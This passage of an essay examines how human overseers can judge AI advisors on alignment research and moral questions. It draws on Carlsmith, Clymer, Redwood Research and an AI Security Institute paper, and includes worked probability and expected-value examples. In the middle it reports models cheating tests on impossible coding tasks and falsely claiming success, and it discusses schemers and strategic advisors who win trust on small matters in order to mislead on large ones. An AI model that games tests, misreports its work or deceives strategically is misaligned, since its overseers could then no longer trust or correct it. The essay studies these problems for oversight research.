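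Nguyen's examples are mostly of people who start out badly wrong, but a small error may be enough. Suppose that moral questions have correct yes-or-no answers, that half the available advisors are right 80% of the time, and that the other half reason from a bad principle and are right 20% of the time. Suppose also that everyone's mistakes are otherwise independent. An overseer who is right 55% of the time will agree with a good advisor on 53% of questions and with a bad one on 47%. For an overseer who is right 45% of the time, the two figures swap.

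If both overseers compare advisors on enough questions and adopt the views of the one who agrees with them most, one overseer will end up right 80% of the time and the other 20%. Neither will notice anything unusual, because each will have found an advisor who agreed with them more than the others did.

Most people are right far more than half the time on easy moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. But someone who is right about nearly everything can still be wrong more often than not about, for example, the treatment of animals. That person would do worse by choosing an advisor on animals for agreeing with them about animals, but might do better by choosing one for agreeing with them about everything else.

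Knowing about the trap doesn't get anyone out of it. People who tend to go easy on their own opinions can try to examine them more strictly, but on an island they would be using the same faulty standards to do so.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith considers what happens when an AI advisor understands far more than the people it advises. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. He thinks some ethical questions may have no objectively correct answer, though people could still care a great deal whether a model extends their values in a way they would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced models to be able to do this kind of philosophy, and worries more about whether they will be inclined to do it.

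His main example is manipulation. A model may have to decide whether a new way of influencing people is manipulative, and may be able to predict that people will approve if it describes the method one way and object if it describes it another. Asking them wouldn't settle the question, because the model's choice of description would determine their answer.

### Which safety research people can judge

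Alignment research includes work that outsiders can check easily and work that even experts can't agree on. In an April 2025 essay on whether AI can safely take over this research, Carlsmith sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them. In what he calls "number go up" fields, people look at a single measure, such as how often a model deceives users on a standard test. In normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test the further predictions that follow from each interpretation. In conceptual research, they can only think about the work and argue. His examples of conceptual work in alignment include overall safety strategies and early proposals for debate between AI models.

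Whether an idea counts as conceptual research depends on whether people can test it by the time they need to judge it. Carlsmith excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a great conceptual advance, because astronomers could check its predictions. Some old ideas about how AI models might deceive their trainers have become testable as models have improved.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical research than conceptual research because people have a good record of judging it. Physicists and biologists have made clear progress and often reach consensus, whereas disagreements in philosophy and futurism tend to persist. Companies also have strong financial reasons to work out how to evaluate AI research in fields such as biology, and their solutions may also work for alignment. He thinks AI systems doing huge amounts of empirical work could then test ways of evaluating conceptual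 research.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives him some support. AI agents developed ways to reduce known failures, such as deception and flattery, and these methods were tested on benchmarks chosen in advance. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. The comparison was uneven, because the people had only one attempt while the agents could keep improving their scores. Anthropic considers such work comparatively safe to automate because its success doesn't depend on fallible human judgment.

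One approach to conceptual questions is to grade arguments instead of conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that few big philosophical debates have ever ended, yet both sides often agree about which arguments are important. One text in their dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

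One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave it almost no credit, presumably because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated its strength at 0.9 out of 1. The human raters much preferred a critique of the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. A layperson who missed this can probably see it once someone points it out.

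Newer models are better at this. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines a larger version of the dataset with two other tests. In August, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, while the best achievable score was probably about 91. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024.

But Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the larger dataset, so a high score on this part of the index mainly means that a model judges arguments as she does. Her colleagues' ratings agreed with hers fairly well, though people who choose to work together may share standards, and an outsider can't tell whether those standards are good.

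An overseer can run another part of the index without any expertise. They ask separate copies of a model for related opinions and check whether the answers are logically consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate "animals are conscious and have rights" as more likely than "animals are conscious". Inconsistent answers show that an advisor is wrong somewhere, but an advisor can pass this test and still be wrong throughout.

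### When sound experiments add up to a false conclusion

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), partly responds to plans like Carlsmith's and gives a reason to be less hopeful than he is about empirical research. Developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty in an artificial situation, and then judge what the result implies about real use. That judgment is conceptual even if every experiment is sound. Carlsmith agrees that it is at least partly conceptual, but expects people to need less AI help with it.

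People have often made such judgments badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake did no serious harm in the meantime, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to spot than human mistakes, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Training a model to produce research that reviewers approve of removes only the errors they notice. Models may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test would learn from the name that it was being tested.

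The evidence can also mislead when every study is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose the developers start with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper is certain to give a favourable result if the model is honest but has a 50% chance of doing so if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there was a 20% chance at the start that the papers shared a false assumption that would make all ten results favourable either way, the same results reduce the probability only to about 17%, and further papers based on that assumption would barely reduce it more.

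### Clymer's case for training AI to seek the truth

Wentworth and others worry that people who can't recognise good alignment research will train AI systems to produce a convincing imitation of it. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, summarises this worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out". He replies that the trainers don't need correct opinions if they can recognise good ways of improving opinions.

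Developers would reward AI agents for responding sensibly to evidence and identifying important uncertainties. To keep graders from rewarding answers just because they agree with them, developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Clymer compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already moving. Several agents, each trained slightly differently, would then research an important question, debate it and give a combined answer.

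He thinks this can be tested. Developers could keep everything written after 2020 out of an agent's training and see whether it predicts later events or discovers the main results of later research, including alignment research completed since then. Success would be good evidence of competence. If an agent rediscovered five years of findings, it would be hard to argue that the agent could only repeat its trainers' mistakes.

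Clymer assumes that the agents aren't "egregiously misaligned" at the start and stay that way as their research becomes more complex. He means that they mostly try to do their job, as most people do, and aren't secretly seeking power or the highest possible score. An agent that cared only about approval would do as well as an honest one on the graded questions, and would depart from the truth only where graders couldn't tell. Clymer acknowledges this and says that developers still need to find ways to rule it out. His argument is therefore a good reply to the worry about ignorant trainers, but it assumes the honesty that an overseer most needs to establish.

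Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on that assumption for the models of that time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially when the work is hard to check. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits some figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Impossible tasks are unusual, and a model that cheats on one isn't necessarily plotting anything, but an agent that wanted only approval would behave this way.

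One commenter on Clymer's post objected that an agent might be neither earnest nor conniving, because it might have no settled aims, or aims that shift with its surroundings. Clymer answered that people in human societies have many confused and conflicting motives too, yet societies still tend to correct their mistakes over time. The commenter thought that most groups of people asked to solve alignment would eventually drift into doing something else, and that AI agents could drift in stranger ways.

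Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a hope that is close to the reverse of Nguyen's trap. If the first AI systems people defer to are honest and wise enough, each generation will make the next more so. People would then need only a good enough start, though the author admits that it is unclear how hard this would be to achieve. As with the overseers who were right 55% and 45% of the time, the same process could lead to a very good or a very bad result, and people on a cognitive island may not be able to tell which result they are heading towards.

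### What helps when there are no outcomes

Learning some of the subject helps most where it has outside checks. A manager at an AI company can learn enough statistics and programming to repeat an experiment, and a failed attempt will show when they have misunderstood something. In ethics, they would have to choose teachers using the same standards that the teachers are supposed to correct. They could still learn to recognise bad arguments like the one about Aunt Dahlia, which would protect them from some bad advisors whatever their moral views.

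The overseer can also ask advisors for predictions that can be checked sooner. Suppose one advisor thinks a safety method will work on models of any ability, and another thinks it will fail once models can recognise every test. If both expect it to work on the next model, a success there won't help the overseer choose between them, so the overseer should look for the earliest prediction on which they disagree. If the optimist gives the method a 90% chance of working on the model after that and the pessimist gives it 30%, a success triples the odds in the optimist's favour. Sometimes, though, the advisors disagree only about models so powerful that a failure would be a disaster.

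How much a test in a nearby field reveals about an advisor depends on how similar the two fields are. *AI for AI for epistemics* notes that it is fairly easy to measure whether a forecast is accurate, but hard to say what makes an explanation of a concept clarifying rather than just satisfying. Bowkis and colleagues point out that without some way of judging the real task, nobody can confirm that success on a substitute carries over to it. They suggest practising on research that people completed after a model's training data ends, or on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, as in sandwiching. Such tests are worth running, but they may be too easy, because the questions people have settled are probably not typical of those that remain open.

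Advisors with different training are less likely to share mistakes, but the overseer can measure how often they do only on questions whose answers become known, and has to hope that the pattern holds for the rest. Nguyen also considers the more radical idea of listening to everybody equally. In simulations by Bert Baumgaertner, this promoted true beliefs only if more confident people were also more often right. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs prevailed. Varied advisors are therefore more useful for finding objections than for voting. If one advisor points out that ten reassuring papers share an assumption, the overseer can check whether they do without deciding who is right about the model.

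### Deciding without settling whom to trust

An overseer who still can't tell whether an advisor is right may have to decide anyway. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 60% chance that the advisor is right about a plan. The plan is worth 100 units if the advisor is right and costs 100 if not, while a safe alternative is worth 10 for certain. On average, the plan is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

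so it beats the safe option. If a mistake would cost 200, the average becomes

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20

and the overseer should choose the safe option, even though the advisor is still more likely to be right than wrong.

If a mistake would cost L, the plan is better than the safe option only when the overseer's confidence in the advisor is above

(L + 10) / (L + 100)

The confidence an overseer needs is 55% when a mistake means a loss of 100, 70% when the loss is 200, and about 99% when it is 10,000. It is hard to see how an overseer could justify 99% confidence on a question where nobody can check the advisor.

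The 60% has to be the overseer's confidence in this particular recommendation, because a strategic advisor may tell the truth about small matters in order to be believed about a large one. For moral questions, the units are also a problem, because people with different values will disagree about how bad a mistake would be.

Reducing the harm a mistake does may be easier than finding a better advisor. Redwood Research suggests that people could defer to AI systems on some tasks and keep others under human control. A commenter on Clymer's post estimated that cheap, fast AI systems that could do week-long programming tasks, but produced no interesting ideas, might speed up safety research five to ten times. People could use such systems without trusting them with the important judgments.

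Carlsmith adds that people often get moral questions wrong without disaster, and that most philosophical mistakes can be corrected later. He worries more about mistakes that become permanent, perhaps in early decisions about how to govern the world after very powerful AI arrives. An overseer could therefore accept uncertain advice on a policy reviewed every year but refuse equally uncertain advice on an irreversible one.

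Waiting has value only if better evidence will come. Suppose a mistake would lose 200 units, and the overseer could learn for certain before acting whether the advisor was right. They would then choose the plan 60% of the time and the safe option otherwise. This would raise the average payoff from 10 units to 64, so the answer is worth up to 54 units.

A weaker test is worth much less. If a correct advisor would always pass it and a mistaken one would pass half the time, a pass would raise the overseer's confidence to 75% and make the plan worth 25. Taking the test and then choosing the better option is worth 22 on average, so the test adds 12. If waiting loses 20 units because a rival company goes ahead in the meantime, the overseer should wait for the certain answer but not for the weaker test.
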